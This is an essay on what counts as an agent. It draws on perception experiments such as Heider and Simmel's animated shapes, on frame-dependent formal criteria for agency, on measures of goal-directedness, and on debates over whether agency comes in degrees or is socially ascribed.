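People sort agents from other things long before they learn any theory of agency, largely by watching how things move. If these judgements reflect habits of human perception, we may learn more about people than about trees from the line between the woman and the tree.

### How people recognise agents

Heider and Simmel (1944), in *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, showed students a film of about two and a half minutes, made by moving cardboard shapes slightly between exposures. In the film, a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move around a rectangle with a side that opens like a door. They asked one group of 34 students to write down what happened. Thirty-three described living beings, usually people, and 19 told a connected story, such as one about two men fighting over a woman. The remaining student described the film almost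 entirely in geometric terms, but she called the large triangle "he" at the end.

The order of movements affects which shape seems to be acting. When the large triangle rushes up to the small one and stops on contact, and the small one then moves off in the same direction, viewers see the large triangle hit the small one. When Heider and Simmel showed another group the film in reverse, the small triangle seemed to do the hitting. Whenever the door opens, it and a shape move together, so that movement doesn't show which is moving the other, but viewers still saw the shape as moving the door. Heider and Simmel attribute this to the fact that the shapes also move on their own elsewhere in the film, while the door never does.

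Babies a couple of days old already turn towards shapes that start moving by themselves or change speed, according to *When shapes are more than shapes*. *Perception of animacy leads to expectation of goal-directed behaviour in dogs* (Gedai, Miklósi and Abdai, 2026) describes a theory that infants have an innate mechanism for telling animate things from inanimate ones, and expect the animate ones to pursue goals efficiently.

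Hernik and Southgate (2012), in *Nine-months-old infants do not need to know what the agent prefers*, tested whether infants use efficiency to attribute goals. They showed 32 infants an animation of a red block that repeatedly took a detour to reach an object. For half of the infants, a wall made the detour necessary. The other half saw the same detour without a wall. The researchers then moved the object to the other side and put a new object in its old place. Infants tend to look longer at events they don't expect. Of the 16 who had seen the wall, 12 looked longer when the block went to the new object than when it went to the familiar one, so they seem to have expected it to keep its goal. Only 7 of the 16 who had seen no wall did the same. Efficiency is a reasonable cue, since several theories of agency also rely on it, but here it led infants to attribute a goal to an animated block.

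Speed also influences adults. In *Timescale Bias in the Attribution of Mind*, Morewedge, Preston and Wegner asked 240 people to rate animals, plants and a rock by marking 115-millimetre lines. One line ran from "does not move at all" to "moves faster than the eye can see", and the other measured how much each thing appeared to have a mind.

| | Average speed rating | Average mind rating |
|---|---|---|
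| Human | 68 | 108 |
| Venus flytrap | 40 | 32 |
| Sunflower | 23 | 11 |
| Vine | 20 | 18 |
| Rock | 13 | 6 |

The further a thing's speed was from human speed, the less people tended to think it had a mind. The average correlations in the three samples were −0.44, −0.50 and −0.63. Among the animals, brain weight did not predict the ratings.

People already have beliefs about lions and sunflowers, so Morewedge and colleagues also showed 63 students films of unfamiliar robots, toy figures and moving shapes, each at one of three speeds. The students attributed more mind to things that moved at about human speed than to things that moved faster or slower. In another experiment, the researchers changed only the speed of the animated people behind a purple blob, and participants again attributed more mind to the blob when it moved at about the people's speed.

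Part of this effect may have little to do with detecting minds. Hernandez, Preston and Hepler found in *Timescale Halo* that people walking at an average speed made a better overall impression than people walking slowly or fast. It is less clear whether that explains the results for robots and blobs.

Morewedge and colleagues suggest that a plant in a time-lapse film might look as if it wanted the light. They did not test this, but if they are right, the speed of a film could affect whether people judge a tree to be an agent, even though the tree itself is the same. A creature that lived a thousand times more slowly than we do might find it obvious that shoots reach for things, and see humans only as a blur. Speeding up a film of a rock makes much less difference, because nothing in it looks like pursuit. Intuition is therefore a less reliable guide to whether a tree is an agent than to whether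 a rock is.

### Four choices

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that formal rules for agency also depend on who applies them. Under their four conditions, adapted mainly from Barandiaran and colleagues, an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its outputs to its inputs in pursuit of that goal. Abel and colleagues claim that checking each condition first requires a separate choice, and they call the four choices together a reference frame.

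An observer has to decide what belongs to a system in order to find its boundary. Abel and colleagues borrow the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, who may treat it as part of herself or of her surroundings. A modeller likewise has to choose the variables in a causal model to find the source of an action, and Kenton and colleagues had already accepted that this choice affects which agents their procedure finds.

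A theorist needs a principle for dismissing silly goals. Without one, a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees can have the goal of doing so, and a rock can have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. The theorist also has to decide which changes count as adapting, since a fixed rule may give a different output for each input while the rule itself stays the same. Abel and colleagues cite an earlier result that any policy counts as adaptive or not depending on which changes the theorist considers meaningful.

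A working thermostat can pass or fail depending on these choices.

| Choice | Permissive frame | Strict frame |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary | The thermometer, switch and heater form one system. | The switch is a system on its own. |
| Source of action | The model leaves out the designer, so the wiring looks like a decision. | The model includes the designer, who made the decision. |
| Goal | Any goal that fits the behaviour counts. | A goal must predict more than "on below 19 degrees" does. |
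| Adaptation | Any change of output with input counts. | Only a change in the rule counts. |

A rock also counts as an agent if the frame is permissive enough. It gives off more heat after a sunny day, which is adaptation if any change of output qualifies, and matching the air's temperature is a goal if anything can be a goal. Even the waking woman fails in a strict enough frame, because a theorist could describe her whole life, including everything she learns, as a single policy that never changes.

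Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical. They haven't defined reference frames mathematically or proved their main claim, and they leave open how to choose a frame. Their four claims also vary in strength. They say that nearly all systems can have or lack a meaningful goal depending on the frame, but they say only that there are cases where the source of a system's action depends on the frame. Their argument therefore doesn't show that every verdict varies among the frames a sensible theorist would consider.

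### Whether some frames are better than others

The term "reference frame" comes from physics. A passenger on a train can be at rest relative to her seat and moving at 100 kilometres an hour relative to the track. Her speed depends on the frame, but it isn't arbitrary, because physicists have a rule for converting one description into the other, and some quantities, such as how fast two trains approach each other, are the same in both frames at ordinary speeds. Theorists of agency have no conversion rule, so they need another way to limit the choice of frame.

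Theorists can insist on using one frame for everything. If they count any change in the woman's output as adaptation, they must do the same for the rock. They can also reject any frame in which everything is an agent or nothing is, because whether something counts as an agent in such a frame tells us nothing about it. This rules out both the most permissive standard of adaptation and the strictest. Kenton and colleagues' causal test sets an intermediate standard, which the woman meets but the rock and the thermostat do not.

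These requirements don't mention people, but they are not enough. The rule "anything over ten kilograms is an agent" meets them, since it uses one frame and gives different verdicts on different things. Abel and colleagues suggest that theorists might choose frames by their power to predict or explain, in the spirit of Dennett's intentional stance. Someone who classifies the woman as an agent can predict that a notice on the shop door will change her route, while knowing that she weighs more than ten kilograms doesn't help with that prediction. Predictive power still leaves some choices open, such as whether her shopping bag is part of her, but few of these affect whether she is an agent.

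Participants in the LessWrong discussion *We are confused about agency* disagreed about whether boundaries exist apart from our descriptions. One said that the separation between an agent and its surroundings is "in the map and not inherent to the territory". Another replied that the bonds within a chair and within the floor are much stronger than those between them, so any detailed enough description will include that gap. Similarly, when two people exchange comments online, far more information flows within each brain than between them. The first participant answered that anyone who speaks of a gap is already using a model of the world. That is true, but it applies equally to claims about rocks or rusting iron, so it gives no special reason to doubt that agents exist.

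### What a measure of goals measures

Rajcic and Søgaard use cases such as the stone that craves cheese to argue that any measure of goal-directedness shows only how well a formal model fits a system, not an objective property of the system.

A goal can be described in many ways. A mouse that runs to some cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just an end to its hunger. It may want to eat the cheese now or keep it for later. One description might include every condition in another plus one more, and the mouse's behaviour will often fit both. This makes it hard to say exactly what the mouse wants. It is much easier to say whether the mouse wants anything, because in all these descriptions it is after something to eat. Descriptions of a rock's goal have nothing like this in common, and saying that the rock wants nothing fits its behaviour at least as well as any of them.

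Rajcic and Søgaard also imagine two mice competing for the cheese. If one moves away from it, the other has to work out whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. The answer depends on what the first mouse expects the second to think. MacDermott and colleagues' measure assumes that an agent's success doesn't depend on what other agents decide. Game theorists can represent both mice, but the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions, which is a serious practical limit. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge, though, that being unable to measure something doesn't show that it is absent.

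They would prefer to watch how behaviour develops in realistic simulations of many interacting systems, without assuming particular goals in advance. They are also open to the milder view that existing measures are useful despite their simplifying assumptions, provided that researchers state those assumptions and use the measures only where appropriate.

A bolder reply is that fit can be objective. Whether a key fits depends on the lock as well as the key, but it isn't a matter of opinion. Dennett thought the same of how well the intentional stance works and whether a pattern is real. Rajcic and Søgaard say that several interpretations can be equally valid if each makes successful predictions in its own context. Dennett could agree, because that still rules out many interpretations. For example, the interpretation that the woman wants to stay exactly where she is fails if she stands up, because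 it predicts that she won't move.

*What is an agent in reductionist materialism?* raises a worry about circularity. If an agent is only an abstraction, somebody has to do the abstracting, and that somebody is an agent. Dennett's account avoids the circle if a description can fit a system without anyone there to give it. Kosoy's reply accepts part of the circle. Her theory starts from one agent's viewpoint and uses that agent's beliefs to define which programs the universe runs. Other agents are among those programs, so they are no more fundamental than rocks. But Kosoy thinks different agents in the same universe can probably agree about which programs are running, which would make the answer objective in that sense.

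How much such agreement would prove depends on why the observers agree. Thirty-three out of 34 students saw living beings in pieces of cardboard, presumably because their visual systems work in much the same way. It would be better evidence that the line is objective if the slow creature that sees shoots reaching for things agreed with us about which things are agents. Kosoy's claim covers many kinds of reasoners, so a proof of it would strongly support objectivity.

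Another reply was that there must be objective criteria for recognising agents, since there are objective criteria for building them. This argument is somewhat persuasive, but recognising agents may be harder than building them. A participant in *We are confused about agency* observed that programmers can write programs they can verify, although they can't verify an arbitrary program. So the lack of a general test for agency is only weak evidence that objective criteria don't exist.

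### Moving the line until the rock falls outside

Ernest Nagel added a condition to his theory of goal-directed systems because a marble in a bowl would otherwise have counted as one. Theorists who remove "stay put" from the list of possible goals do so to exclude rocks. If theorists keep adjusting their definitions until rocks no longer qualify, they are deciding that rocks aren't agents rather than discovering it.

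The usual defence is that people test every theory against clear cases. Even Rajcic and Søgaard do this when they object that MacDermott and colleagues' measure gives unintuitive results in some cases. It is hard to see why that would matter if a measure could not be right or wrong.

However, passing such a test may mean very little. Tossing a coin for each case would give the right answer for both the rock and the waking woman one time in four. With 20 clear cases, it would get them all right only about one time in a million, but the cases are not independent checks if people judge all of them by the same cue. Suppose the list has dogs, birds and people on one side and stones, chairs and cups on the other. The rule "moves by itself at something like human speed" would sort most of these correctly, so a theory that fits the list may have captured only a habit of perception.

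A better list would include cases where the cues are misleading. Heider and Simmel's cardboard triangle looks like an agent but isn't one. A patient under anaesthetic doesn't look like an agent, though few people think she has lost her goals. A rule that classified both correctly would improve on watching for movement, which gets both wrong.

A theorist's reason for changing a definition also matters. Chalmers strengthened his conditions because of what running a program requires, and the stronger conditions apply to desktop computers as well as rocks. Removing "stay put" from the list of goals has no comparable justification.

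The opposite danger is fitting a theory too closely to intuition. Nesov suggests that a good theory might find agents people can't recognise, and a theory fitted this way would never find any. The lineage of trees that seems to pass Kenton and colleagues' causal test may be one such agent, since nobody can watch it adapt over thousands of generations. But a critic may reasonably ask how we would distinguish such a discovery from a mistake. The best answer is probably that the classification should help us predict something. Someone who treats the lineage as pursuing offspring should be able to predict how it will change in a new environment better or more easily than someone who doesn't.

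### Doing without a sharp line

The biologist Michael Levin treats agency as a matter of degree and orders systems partly by what it takes to change their behaviour. A clock needs new parts, a thermostat needs only a new setting, an animal can learn from rewards, and a person may respond to a reason. On this approach, experiments determine where a tree belongs in this order, and nobody has to defend an exact point at which agency begins.

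In *Agents without Agency*, Timaite and Castelle reject talk of degrees of agency. They quote the anthropologist Laura Ahearn, who thought it was not useful to speak of more or less agency because agency isn't a measurable quantity. Her objection is strongest against a single scale. A tree is better than a person at replacing lost limbs, while a person is better at acting on news, so anyone who gives each of them one number must decide how much weight each ability gets.

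One participant in *We are confused about agency* described agents as an "empirical cluster" of things that share properties such as learning and planning, and doubted that agency has a natural sharp definition. The toy example below illustrates this idea with invented scores out of ten.

| | Recovers from disturbance | Learns | Plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tree | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| Dog | 8 | 7 | 4 |
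| Waking human | 9 | 10 | 10 |

We can measure the distance between two things by squaring the difference in each column, adding the squares and taking the square root. The tree is 8.1 from the rock and 7.2 from the dog, so it belongs with the dog. If we leave out the first column, the tree is 1 from the rock and still 7.2 from the dog, so it belongs with the rock. The human is far from the rock either way, at 16.8 with the first column and 14.1 without it. The choice of features is another frame, and in this example it changes the tree's grouping but not the human's.

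Among the hard cases, the same participant counted a nematode worm, an ant swarm and the company Amazon as agents, but not evolution, and considered a thermostat at best a very weak agent. Tom Everitt, by contrast, had described a reflex as a decision by evolution. Defining agency as a cluster of typical features can't settle that disagreement, because evolution has some of those features and lacks others.

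The original post compared agency to biological life, which takes many forms and works by many mechanisms. A critic replied that biologists after Linnaeus had a good system of categories but still lacked fundamental concepts, such as evolution and the networks by which genes regulate one another. If our understanding of agency is at a similar stage, the cluster view may be accurate for now, and a later theory may explain why the features of agency tend to occur together. Adlam and colleagues offer a small part of such an explanation by arguing that a system of limited size can't succeed in many new situations without predicting the results of its actions.

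Timaite and Castelle hold that agency is a status people give to things in their dealings with one another, so it can vary with the observer and the legal setting. To show how people assign this status, they point to languages that mark "the boy" differently in "the boy threw the rock" and "the boy fell". They also cite a study in which chatbots seemed like agents to some users but not to others. They worry that companies could avoid blame for what their AI models do by persuading the public that the models are agents.

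This is a sensible way to study whom people hold responsible, but a less convincing account of what agents are. Money depends on what people accept, so a banknote would be mere paper if everybody stopped accepting it. But the woman would still go out for milk if everybody stopped regarding her as an agent. Lindstrøm (2015) mentions in *Agency ‘in itself’* that earlier Europeans and Americans presumed that slaves had inferior souls or none. If communities decided who is an agent, a community that denied agency to its slaves could not have been mistaken. Lindstrøm insists on the difference between studying how people attribute agency and finding out what has it.

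Lindstrøm mainly criticizes archaeologists who attribute agency to objects. One of them had argued that a Roman road still acts on people because it lies beneath Oxford Street in London and directs where they walk. Lindstrøm objects that a term that applies to everything has no meaning and explains nothing, and proposes to distinguish acts from mere effects. If a rock or a tree falls on a house, the damage is an effect of gravity and perhaps wind. When a man shoots someone, only the man acts, because he could have chosen another weapon, while the gun had no choice about who used it.

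The objection works against a yes-or-no concept of agency. If the road and the woman are both agents, calling her an agent can't explain how she differs from the road. The objection is weaker if agency comes in degrees. Every rock, tree and person has mass, but the word "mass" is still useful because masses differ.

Lindstrøm also says that a tree only reacts when its roots grow into a wall, while an insect that eats the wall acts, because its nervous system gives it some capacity to choose, change and learn. But in that case the distinction depends on flexibility rather than on nerves, and a creeping cinquefoil, which adjusts its growth to its neighbours, seems to have a little flexibility too.
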